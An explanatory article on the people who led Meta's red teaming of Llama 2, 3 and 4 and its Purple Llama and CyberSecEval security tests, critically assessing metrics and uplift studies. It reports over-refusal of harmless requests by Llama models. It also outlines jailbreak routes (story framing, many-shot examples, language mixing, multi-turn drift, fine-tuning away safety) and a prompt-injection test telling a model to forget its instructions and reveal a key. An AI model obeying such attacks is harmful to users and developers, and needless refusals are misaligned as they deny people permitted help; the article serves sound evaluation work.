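# Who led Meta's red teaming of Llama models and its Purple Llama project

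## The people who led adversarial testing at Meta

Llama is Meta's family of large language models (AI systems that read and write text). Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and let people download both and run them on their own machines. Before each release, Meta's staff and outside testers looked for ways to make the models give harmful answers. In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project that gives other developers free tools and tests for doing the same.

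Several people led this work. Cristian Canton Ferrer ran Facebook's AI Red Team and later its Responsible AI organisation, and was the person reporters usually quoted. Aaron Grattafiori and Ivan Evtimov led the attacks on Llama 3. Joshua Saxe started the work on cybersecurity. Canton Ferrer and Saxe have since left Meta.

### Red teaming, open weights and fine-tuning

The US military used "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union in its planning exercises, according to the online publication Indicator. Security professionals then borrowed the term for imitating an intruder to find holes in a network. Red teaming a language model mostly means writing prompts that might produce a "violating response", an answer that breaks the developer's safety guidelines, and reporting the prompts that work to people who can fix the problem.

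A benchmark is a fixed set of questions about known harms, while a red team also looks for new ones, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on their work at Microsoft. They found that simple handwritten prompts often did as well as attacks that use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that will break it. Those attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

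Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers set during training), run the model and alter it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, retrain it, switch it off, or add a guardrail, which is separate software that blocks unsafe requests and answers. Meta can publish a better Llama, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

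Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, adds a further difficulty. Meta used it to teach the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply. Pushkar Mishra, who helped organise the Llama 2 red team, listed this problem as unsolved in a slide deck on the project. In *Making Large Language Models Safe*, Mishra asks how easily an outsider could undo the safety training, and sets the very demanding goal that doing so in future models should be no easier than training a model of similar size from scratch. With Llama 2, an attacker could avoid having to undo the safety training, because Meta also released the pretrained version, which had no safety fine-tuning.

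Finding a flaw before release is much more useful than finding it a week later, when Meta can fix it only for users who choose to update.

### Facebook's AI Red Team

Canton Ferrer came to adversarial testing from computer vision. According to *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a 2024 biography from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, he worked at the motion-capture company Vicon from 2009 to 2012 and at Microsoft Research from 2012 to 2016. He then joined Facebook's Community Integrity division and led its computer vision team, which dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media. The year he joined Facebook, 2016, comes from *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director*, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's 2025 press statement announcing his next job.

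The adversaries in those years were users trying to get past Facebook's filters. In February 2019, some Instagram users discovered that placing a grid or a scatter of dots over a nude photo could fool the automated porn filter, according to Wired's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). Facebook's engineers retrained the filter, which they could do because it ran on Facebook's own machines. The AI Red Team's job was to find such tricks before users did. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, Forbes, 2023) describes the team's internal contests and "risk-a-thons", in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes past the company's detectors.

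One product of the team was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to build software that recognises AI-generated video. Facebook's chief technology officer wrote in September 2020 that the idea came out of a meeting with the AI Red Team "last Spring". Researchers across the field had been improving deepfakes faster than methods for detecting them, and the contest was meant to give them a reason to work on detection instead. More than 2,000 people took part and produced over 35,000 detection models.

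The Barcelona centre also credits Canton Ferrer with creating "the industry's first AI Red Team" in 2020. Both the year and "first" look wrong. Facebook announced the contest's results in June 2020, so the meeting that started it almost certainly took place in spring 2019, and the red team already existed by then. Shrivastava also gives 2019 as the founding year. Microsoft's AI Red Team seems to be older. Bullwinkel and colleagues date its official start to 2018, and Shrivastava likewise reports that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded it five years before September 2023. Both accounts presumably come from Microsoft, which has reasons to prefer an early date, but nothing on Facebook's side is earlier than 2019. Even if Microsoft's team began with ordinary software security, its work included evasion attacks on machine-learning models from the start, and these are the same kind of attack as fooling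 a porn filter.

The evidence that he led the team is much stronger. Facebook's technology chief named him as its leader at the time, in the same September 2020 post. Others helped run the team. Stefan Hermanek's RSA Conference speaker biography lists him as its product manager and the organiser of its first meeting with red teamers from other companies and universities. Joanna Bitton, who later worked on the Llama red teams, was an original member.

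### Responsible AI, and the 21 organisers of the Llama 2 red team

Meta's Responsible AI organisation worked on fairness, robustness, safety and transparency. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge of it in 2018 and left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the Barcelona centre, Canton Ferrer led the area from 2021.

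Sources differ on how much of it he led. In August 2023 an NPR report on the hacker conference DEF CON, carried by Michigan Public (2023), called him head of engineering for responsible AI. A few weeks later Shrivastava called him "engineering lead of Responsible AI" and, in the same article, head of the AI red team. The wider title, head of the whole organisation, appears in the UPF biography and in the statement from his new employer. Neither is independent of him, whereas a reporter's description is at least partly so. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, another speaker biography, gives his title as "Engineering Head" and says he had "previously supported" the red team. Managers at Meta used "supported" to mean that they managed a team, as Saxe (2026) recalls in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*.

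The best evidence on who ran the Llama 2 testing is the list of credits that Meta published with the model in July 2023. It thanks a "large internal red team" and names 21 organisers:

- Dan Bikel, Joanna Bitton, Sean Brooks, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Li Chen, Ivan Evtimov and Aaron Fields
- Aaron Grattafiori, Laurie H, Qing Hu, Imanol Arrieta Ibarra, Semarley Jarrett, Harshit Maheshwari and Aram Markosyan
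- Pushkar Mishra, David Renardy, Chris Rohlf, Rashi Rungta, Davide Testuggine, Michael Tontchev and Matt Wilde

Meta marked none of the 21 red team organisers as the head. The paper divides its authors into two groups of leaders, 13 people in all, followed by core contributors and then contributors. Four of the organisers, Canton Ferrer, Bikel, Mishra and Rungta, are listed as contributors. The other 17, including Grattafiori and Evtimov, appear only in the acknowledgements.

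The author credits are weak evidence that Canton Ferrer was not in charge of Llama 2's safety. They reflect work on the model itself, so a manager whose staff tested it might well appear low on the list. Shrivastava counts about 20 Meta employees among the 350 people who tested the model, and they may well be this same group of organisers.

Mishra writes in his slides that he led "the responsible GenAI efforts" for Llama and for Meta's image generator. That is his own description, and people at Meta mostly applied the word "lead" to themselves. It's compatible with both the credits and Canton Ferrer's title if one man ran the organisation and the other ran the Llama work inside it. Job titles don't settle who led the work because, by Saxe's account, every engineer at Meta had the title "software engineer", whatever their level.

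### The break-up of November 2023

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team four months after Llama 2 came out. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the breakup. Most of the staff went to the Generative AI product division, which Meta had formed that February, and some went to AI Infrastructure. The trade publication Verdict reported that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team had already shrunk after layoffs earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

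People sometimes confuse this with an earlier closure. In September 2022 Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation, a separate group of around two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to spot harms to society in Facebook's products. Fortune (2022) reported that most members would get other roles, though not all were guaranteed one.

The 2023 break-up does not seem to have ended the testing. By August 2024, three of the four people who presented Meta's Llama 3 red teaming in public listed their department as "GenAI Trust & Safety", as one would expect after the move. One of them, Maya Pavlova, had earlier worked on Responsible AI's systems for measuring fairness. But the testers no longer had a place outside the division that built and shipped the products. It is reasonable to worry that this made it harder for them to object to a release,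 though the reports of the reorganisation contain no evidence either way.

UPF still called Canton Ferrer head of "the Responsible AI organization" in 2024, after Meta had supposedly dissolved it. A smaller organisation may have carried on under the same name, or UPF's biography of him may have been out of date.

### The Llama 3 red team

Pavlova, Evtimov, Bitton and Grattafiori gave a talk called *Taming the Beast* at DEF CON in August 2024 (Pavlova and Evtimov, 2024). Most of what is public about their roles comes from their biographies in the conference listing. Speakers normally write these themselves, and the jokes in these biographies suggest that the four did so.

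Evtimov has the most specific claim to the role, as tech lead for red teaming Llama 3 and, before that, Code Llama (a version for programmers) and two audio models, AudioBox and Seamless. He had studied attacks on machine-learning systems at the University of Washington. Grattafiori called himself "a lead" for AI red teaming at Meta, which suggests there were others. His background was in breaking into computer networks. He had spent a long time as a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, then more than six years running Meta's "cyber" red team, which simulated ransomware and supply-chain attacks on the company.

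Bitton led automation, safety and red teaming on several internal projects. She also wrote AugLy, a free library that distorts images, audio, text and video so testers can check whether a classifier still recognises them. Pavlova worked on automating attacks that people had carried out by hand.

These accounts have some outside support, because Meta's credits for Llama 2 had named Bitton, Evtimov and Grattafiori as organisers a year earlier. That list does not include Pavlova, so the biography is the only source for her role.

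### Joshua Saxe and the security workstream

Saxe, who had been chief scientist at the security company Sophos, joined Meta in summer 2022. The speaker biography for his undated talk *How should we act to ensure AI cybersecurity safety* describes him as leading Meta's efforts to build security into its language models. According to his 2026 memoir, he came to this work on his own initiative rather than by appointment. His first project at Meta used language models for content moderation. It grew into a whole department, and he handed his part of it to colleagues. He then spent about six weeks without a project of his own, while a manager hinted that he might lose his job, until he moved into an opening in the security organisation. He got involved with Llama by reading the team's posts on Workplace, Meta's internal version of Facebook, and messaging people there about starting a security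 workstream.

If that is right, a good part of Llama's security testing began because one employee asked. That reflects well on Meta's openness, but it is a less reassuring way to decide what to test before releasing a model that can't be recalled.

Saxe writes that Meta measured everything its employees did and that the measurements fed into bonuses, promotions and layoffs. He says people therefore constantly gamed them and spent effort on numbers that didn't reflect the real problem. By his estimate, Meta pushed out roughly 20% of its staff each year. Employees may have gamed safety scores too, since their reviews can depend on benchmark results, but Saxe doesn't say that they did. He also credits the same system of rewards and punishments with "some great AI security work".

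This is one man's view, which he wrote from memory on the day Meta laid off a tenth of its staff. But he had little personal reason for a grudge. He always got the "greatly exceeds" rating except during the bad period, and he resigned in February 2026, right after a promotion, to start a company.

### Safety testing at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Cyrus Nikolaidis, who worked on the CyberSecEval security tests and on Llama's guardrail software, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now develops Meta's most advanced models, in June 2025. On his personal website, *Cyrus Nikolaidis*, he calls himself a tech lead for safety evaluations and for oversight of models and products. That title doesn't necessarily mean he heads either area, and he doesn't claim to. He worked on the system that monitored live use of Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026.

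It is unclear who heads the work. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that set out its testing rules alongside Muse Spark, names nobody. The question briefly seemed settled in June 2026, when Meta hired three of the founders of Virtue AI, a startup that sold automated red teaming and guardrails, to stress-test its safety measures (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). The best known of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, became a vice president of AI research and was to report to Nat Friedman, one of the heads of the Labs, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

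The arrangement lasted a little over three months. On October 2, 2026, Meta confirmed that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), published the same day, reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, attributed the decision to clashing work styles and said the Labs remained focused on safety. Stone did not name a replacement.

Most of the earlier leaders whose later jobs are known left Meta. Canton Ferrer became associate director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in June 2025. Mishra moved to Google DeepMind, where, according to his slides, he works on the safety and alignment of advanced AI. Saxe writes that many colleagues he looked up to had gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but he doesn't name them. Grattafiori, Evtimov, Bitton and Pavlova were still at Meta when they spoke at DEF CON in August 2024.

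## How the Llama 2 and Llama 3 red teams worked

### The Llama 2 exercises

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2 before its release, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper Meta published with the model. If Shrivastava's count of about 20 Meta employees is right, nearly all the testers were contractors or worked for vendors. Their fields included cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. The writers' skills were useful, since one tester reported that asking for a song or a story reliably got early versions of the model to produce material they would otherwise refuse.

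Meta wanted so many people because it was looking for rare failures. In his slides on the project, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, Canton Ferrer wrote that benchmarks "do not tell the whole story" and that red teaming lets testers explore "the long tails", meaning rare and unusual requests.

Testers started with definitions of the risk categories and only a handful of examples of risky conversations. Each then joined a subteam that worked on one category of risk, such as human trafficking or bad medical advice, or one type of attack, such as misspelt requests or long conversations. After each dialogue they wrote with the model, testers recorded the kind of risk and rated its degree on a five-point scale, so the person who designed an attack also judged how serious the result was.

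After each exercise, Meta's staff analysed the length of the dialogues, the risks they covered and the ratings. They then used the data to train the model further, both in fine-tuning and in the later stage where it learned from feedback on its answers. The testers attacked each new internal version in the same way over several months.

*Llama 2* describes some of the changes testers saw across versions of the model. The earliest versions tended to produce harmful material without any sign that something was wrong. Slightly later ones called a request inappropriate but answered it anyway. Meta says the last versions no longer did this.

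### What γ measured

Meta tracked progress with a number it called γ (gamma):

γ = prompts that produced a violating response ÷ hours of testing, added up over all testers

On the 7B model, the smallest Llama 2, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 successful prompts per person-hour over several rounds. The average time a tester needed for each success rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

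*Llama 2* calls γ the model's "robustness", which is confusing because a lower γ means the model is harder to break.

γ fell to a quarter of its earlier value, a large drop, and I see no reason to doubt that the model improved. But γ also depends on the testers. If the best testers leave after the second round, or the rest get bored, γ falls even if the model hasn't changed. It also falls if people keep trying tricks that the last round of training fixed, though a new trick might work just as well as the old ones did. Practice can raise γ, because testers who get better at breaking models make an improved model look worse than it is. Meta doesn't give the number of rounds or hours, or say whether the same people took part throughout, so it's impossible to separate these effects.

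γ also treats all violations alike. Medical advice without a disclaimer counts as much as usable help with a crime, and 45 successes could be 45 versions of one trick. And 0.45 isn't all that low for a model people can download. Someone as skilled as Meta's testers could expect to break it three or four times in an eight-hour day, with no company watching.

Meta also measured how often a new version safely handled prompts that had drawn unsafe responses in earlier exercises. The average was 90%.

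This is a sensible check that old problems stay fixed, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles new attacks. Meta had trained the model on data from those same exercises, so the test overlapped with the training data. Meta could have kept some of the prompts out of training and tested on those, but it doesn't report doing so. If anything, the 10% of prompts that still worked are more informative than those that failed.

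### The separate human evaluation

Meta compared Llama 2 with other models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, made up of 1,351 single questions and 623 conversations with several turns. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful). An answer counted as a violation only if at least two raters gave it a 1 or 2.

By this measure, the Llama 2 chat models did as well as or better than the others, including ChatGPT and the open model Falcon. All the models tended to give more unsafe answers in longer conversations. Llama 2's weakest area was unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer.

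This is better evidence than γ for comparing models, because the raters used the same scale and prompts for all of them. The raters agreed closely on Llama 2's answers, scoring 0.92 where 1 is perfect agreement. But they agreed less on models that gave many bad answers, so the 0.92 is probably partly due to how few of Llama 2's answers were hard to judge. Meta chose the prompts, using the same risk categories that had guided its safety training. Meta warns in *Llama 2* that the results depend on the prompts, the guidelines and the individual raters.

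### Languages, refusals and weapons

The Llama 2 testers checked only the model's English answers for harmful content, though they wrote some prompts in other languages because that is a known way around safety training. About 90% of the training text was English, and Meta told users to be cautious when using the model in other languages.

A model that refused every request would have a γ of zero, so it also matters how often Llama 2 refused harmless ones. Meta found that the chat model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous when they weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. Wrong refusals became more common as Meta added more safety data in training, and Meta concedes in the paper that its safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". When it released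 the first Llama 3 models, Meta (2024) acknowledged developers' complaints about such refusals and gave "How do I kill a computer program?" as an example of a question a model should answer.

Meta says it specifically tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It doesn't describe the tasks, the testers or what they compared the model with. "Marginal" could mean that the model gave no more help than a search engine would, or a little more. The word "mitigated" suggests that the testers found something. This is a poor record for the risk that most worries critics of open weights, although few companies had published anything much better in 2023.

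### What changed with Llama 3

Llama 3 had more capabilities for the red team to attack than Llama 2 did. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, while the Llama 3.1 models of July 2024 could take in 128,000, roughly the length of a book. The Llama 3.1 models also worked in eight languages and could use tools such as web search. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), whose safety section is the main source on this red teaming, reports that the testers began with one capability at a time and then tried them in combination.

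Long inputs let an attacker fill the conversation with invented examples of the model misbehaving, which makes it more likely to misbehave. Meta trained Llama 3 on cases where it should behave well despite such examples, and reports that this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 of them. The testers also found that a conversation could drift from a harmless start to a very harmful answer, and that the model had trouble recovering once it had misbehaved. They expected this to get worse as models handle longer conversations.

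The work on languages filled the biggest gap in the Llama 2 testing. Meta found that safety training in English didn't work well for other languages, so it collected separate data for each and hired specialists who knew particular countries. Mixing languages in one conversation easily led to more harmful answers. The models were also vulnerable in languages with little training data, though the answers were often too poor to help an attacker much. When given tools, early versions sometimes ran a harmful search if it was bundled with harmless ones.

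Meta measured the results on its own benchmarks, with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. It counted both violations and false refusals, which is better than using γ alone. Without added guardrails, the largest model, Llama 3 405B, violated the rules much less often than a rival open model, but it also refused more harmless requests. Meta didn't publish a γ for Llama 3, so there is no way to tell whether a skilled tester would have found Llama 3 harder to break than Llama 2.

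### Automated attacks

Manual testing is slow, and a new version of a model can undo earlier fixes. For some kinds of attack, Meta's testers therefore used a second language model that sends prompts to the target model and adjusts them over several turns based on its replies. In the description of their DEF CON talk, Pavlova and Evtimov said they would cover this "novel approach to multi-turn adversarial AI agents" and the problems in measuring the results.

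In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) argue that software should repeat known attacks while human testers look for new ones. They built a system at Meta, called GOAT, to do this. Given ten attempts at each harmful request in a public benchmark, GOAT succeeded at least once for 91% of the requests with Llama 3.1 70B and 94% with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A closed model did slightly worse, so Llama was not unusually weak. But the results depend heavily on the attacker. A model can do well when tested once on each prompt and still fail when a program makes repeated attempts.

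Automated testing mostly covers what its designers have thought of. Meta seems to have understood this limit, and it kept using human testers.

### The chemical and biological uplift study

In April 2024, Meta said it would decide whether and how to release its largest Llama 3 model after further safety evaluations. To inform that decision, it replaced the single word "marginal" with an uplift study, an experiment that tests whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

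*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from getting the materials to delivering the weapon. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use the internet, and the rest could also use Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code.

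Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts typically give their scores separately, see what the others thought and then revise their own. Meta combined the scores for each stage into one total.

The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better overall, with either the 70B or the 405B model, or in either chemical or biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

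The design is good because it has a control group, uses the internet as the baseline for comparison, and tests the model with useful tools. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) adds that outside experts helped with the testing.

Meta doesn't give the number of teams, which makes "no significant uplift" hard to interpret, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. By the usual calculation, a study with ten teams in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much teams' scores normally vary), which would be a huge effect. With fifty teams in each group, the benefit would need to be a little under 0.6 standard deviations. Meta says it did this kind of calculation beforehand and that its sample was big enough, but it doesn't say how big an effect the study could have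 missed. Separate results for each model or weapon type are even weaker evidence because they rest on fewer teams.

Meta could easily have published the number of participants, as it did for its study of cyberattacks, which had 62 volunteers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, lists 45 participants for a similar exercise at the RAND Corporation, which also found no statistically significant uplift. The review's information on RAND is also incomplete, with the models tested marked as "not specified". The review describes the field's methods as nascent, which seems fair.

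The study also covered only people with little or moderate skill, so it doesn't show whether Llama 3 would help a trained specialist. Meta doesn't say whether the teams used a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Because the weights are open, an attacker could download them and remove that training. If the model refused some of the teams' requests, the study may have understated how much it could help such an attacker.

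### Child safety

To test child safety, experts used several methods of attack, each with set objectives, to try to get Llama 3 to produce material that would put children at risk. Content specialists did further tests that took account of differences between countries. Meta used the findings to fine-tune the model and extend its benchmarks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta gives no figures for these tests. There are good reasons to withhold the prompts and answers, but publishing the violation rates before and after fine-tuning would have revealed little about them.

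### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 but published much less about how it tested the model than it had for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, found a model card (a short document describing the model) but no research paper.

In that card, Meta (2025) says that experts helped it set goals for the red team, such as extracting harmful information. The team again included specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and particular countries. Meta gives no headcount, hours or violation rates. Child-safety tests now covered prompts with several images, but Meta doesn't report the results.

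The section on chemical and biological weapons is the most disappointing. Meta says it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to see whether Llama 4 could make attackers more capable, but doesn't report the results. It states a conclusion only for cyberattacks, where it says the models don't plausibly enable a catastrophe. Perhaps the weapons results were as reassuring as Llama 3's, but then it is odd to leave them out.

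Meta said in the launch announcement that it had used GOAT to imitate attackers of medium skill, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public material. Meta also reported fewer refusals than with Llama 3, especially on political and social topics.

### What outsiders can check

Because the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can attack the exact models Meta released, as often as they like, and check whether Llama 3 really refuses fewer harmless questions than Llama 2. Nobody can reliably run such tests on a model that its owner can change at any time.

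Meta's own numbers are hard for outsiders to check. The γ of 1.8 in the Llama 2 results was measured on an early internal version that outsiders don't have, and recalculating it would also require the testers' logs. For Llama 3, Meta admits that its safety figures are "not reproducible externally" because the benchmarks are private, and it doesn't name the rival models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models on published test prompts. An independent group could run its own uplift study on Llama 3, but it would have to find the teams and the weapons experts, and it would struggle to explain any difference from Meta's results.

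Meta has published hardly anything about its risk testing of Llama 4 that outsiders can check. The *Meta Transparency Report*, in which the Stanford research centre CRFM grades the company's disclosures, credited Meta for listing the risks it considered and releasing the weights. It gave Meta zero for publishing risk results, letting others reproduce them, naming outside evaluators who tested the model before release, and showing what difference the safety training made.

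## Purple Llama and the CyberSecEval tests

Meta kept most of its red-teaming data private, but it published many of its cybersecurity tests so that anyone could run them on any model. It published them through Purple Llama, a project it launched on December 7, 2023. The name comes from purple teaming, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together. According to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), the project was meant to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to use AI responsibly. Meta named about 20 partners, including AMD, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, but said little about what most of them would do.

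The two main parts of the first release were Llama Guard, a guardrail model, and CyberSecEval, a set of security tests. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B to label a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe.

Simon Willison (2023), in *Announcing Purple Llama*, a blog post with the same title as Meta's, complained that the launch had almost nothing on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a stranger's email that makes an assistant forward the user's inbox. Meta's accompanying guide for developers mentioned prompt injection once and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is a different problem usually called jailbreaking. Willison thought prompt injection mattered far more than either of the things CyberSecEval measured, and guessed that Meta had said so little because, like everyone else, it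 had no idea how to fix it.

### How the first CyberSecEval scored models

Saxe was the contact for the first three CyberSecEval papers. The first, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), tested how often seven models from Meta and OpenAI suggested insecure code and how often they agreed to help with cyberattacks.

For the coding tests, Meta wrote a program called the Insecure Code Detector, with 189 rules that spot 50 kinds of risky practice in eight programming languages. The team ran it over open-source code to find risky lines. Some tests gave the model the ten lines before a risky one and had it continue, while others gave it a written instruction to produce similar code. The detector then checked the model's code.

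On average, the models produced insecure code in 30% of tests. Every test starts from a place where somebody had already written insecure code, so the 30% doesn't apply to everything the models write. When the team checked 50 answers per language by hand, 96% of the answers the detector had flagged were insecure, but it had caught only 79% of the insecure ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the average to about 36%.

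The coding half has drawn the most criticism. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues call Meta's work useful but say its key drawbacks are in how it detects insecure code. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University, say the tasks are unclear and the benchmark doesn't check both whether code is secure and whether it works. The second flaw is serious because a model that writes useless code can pass.

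Bhatt and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a quality score, which measures how closely the model's code resembles the original. But the original code is insecure, so a model that avoids the mistake scores slightly lower than one that copies it. This may explain part of their best-known finding, that models which are better at coding suggest more insecure code, but probably not all of it, because Meta later saw a similar pattern when it compared models by size.

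For the cyberattack tests, security professionals wrote fragments of requests, which the team combined and varied with a language model. This gave 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Other Llama models judged whether the answers would help an attacker. By that measure, the tested models complied with 53% of requests on average (the paper also gives 52%). A manual check of 465 answers showed that the judgments were fairly accurate.

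The number is still hard to interpret, because many of the requests could have come from someone doing honest security work. People who defend a network, for example, routinely scan it for open ports.

### What version 2 added

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) addressed that ambiguity by adding harmless requests that look suspicious, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses. It also tested whether models could exploit flaws in small programs and whether they would misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run the code it writes. The models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests to misuse the interpreter.

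Version 2 also added tests for prompt injection, whose absence Willison had complained about four months earlier. In a typical test, the developer gives the model a secret key and instructs it not to reveal it. The user then tells the model to forget its instructions and asks for the key. Such attacks worked 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. The tests used only single messages.

### Version 3: risks to third parties

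Meta published the third version in July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 models. In *CyberSecEval 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) assessed eight risks. Four were risks to third parties, the people someone might use the model to attack. The other four were risks to developers who build the model into an application, and to their users. Unlike these developers, an attacker running a private copy has no good reason to add guardrails.

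The first third-party risk was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person and tries to trick them, for example into opening a malicious file. Meta used versions of Llama 3 without safety training, so refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. A language model played the victim, with an invented job, interests and background, and the model under test tried to win its trust over several messages. A judge model scored 250 cases for each model tested.

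Four people also rated the models on ten cases each, without knowing which model was which. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge model's (r = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up moderately convincing phishing, but was unlikely to be more dangerous than models already available.

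The comparison between models seems reasonable. But the correlation only means that the judge and the four raters tended to prefer the same attempts, and the sample was small. Nobody in the experiment was being phished, so the scores don't measure how many real people would open the file.

### The cyberattack uplift study

Meta's uplift study tested whether Llama 3 405B helped people break into computers. The 62 volunteers were all Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking systems, and the other half, the "novices", had technical jobs and knew how to use a Linux terminal. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama.

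Both machines came from the easier levels of Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking. Each challenge had four phases: finding the machine's services, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using records of what they had typed.

The novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. On phases they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with Llama. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither group's completion rates differed significantly between the two hours (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If Llama made no difference to the novices, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as theirs about a third of the time.

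The study could detect only large effects because people's results varied so much. The novices averaged about one phase each, and the total gain was seven phases among 31 people. A few lucky guesses, or a few people who happened to know the software on the second machine, could explain that gain. Wan and colleagues say their sample was smaller than they wanted.

The order of the two hours is a bigger weakness, because everyone used Llama second. Whether or not Llama helped, volunteers could have done better in the second hour because they had practised, or worse because they were tired or had a meeting straight afterwards. Meta varied which machine people attacked first, so differences in difficulty between the machines should roughly cancel out, but it could also have given half the volunteers Llama in the first hour.

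No novice took full control of a machine in either hour, so the study is decent evidence that Llama 3 405B couldn't turn a technically minded beginner into a capable hacker in an hour. It's weak evidence that the model gave no help. Meta calls the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but correctly says in the appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about what caused the difference. Meta did publish enough detail for readers to see these problems.

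### Attacks without a human

Meta also let four models attack a Windows server on their own in 85 runs. Each model could issue commands from a Linux machine for 100 turns and had a list of five leaked passwords, one of which worked. The models were good at finding network services but mostly made little progress after that, and none completed any of the challenges Meta rated high-risk. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low.

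In a separate test of exploiting software flaws, Llama 3 405B did best, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). But the test used toy programs far smaller than real software.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the models for these tasks or give them more elaborate agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. Google researchers had already used such software in a project called Naptime, which Wan and colleagues themselves say raised scores on the CyberSecEval 2 tests by up to 20 times.

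This is the most important criticism of the suite. A test used to decide whether a model is safe to release should show what a determined attacker could get out of it, and Naptime suggests that Meta's tests fell far short of that. The models' lack of good tools doesn't matter much for ranking them, since it affects them all. Meta knew about the Naptime result before it published version 3 and left the problem for future work.

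### Risks to developers, and the guardrails

Wan and colleagues paired each of the four risks to developers with a guardrail that Meta released free of charge:

| Risk | Llama 3 405B alone | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting insecure code | 31% of autocomplete tests, 39% of tests with a written instruction | Code Shield blocks code that the Insecure Code Detector flags |
| Prompt injection | 22% of attacks worked | Prompt Guard caught 71% of injections hidden in other material |
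| Misusing a code interpreter | Complied 1% of the time | Llama Guard 3 cut this to zero |
| Helping with cyberattacks | Refused about as often as similar models | Llama Guard 3 cut violations by half |

Llama 3 405B was about as vulnerable as its competitors. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, produced insecure code in 30% of autocomplete tests. Prompt injections succeeded against the smallest Llama 3 model, 8B, 19% of the time, but with only 251 test cases, the difference between 19% and 22% could easily be chance.

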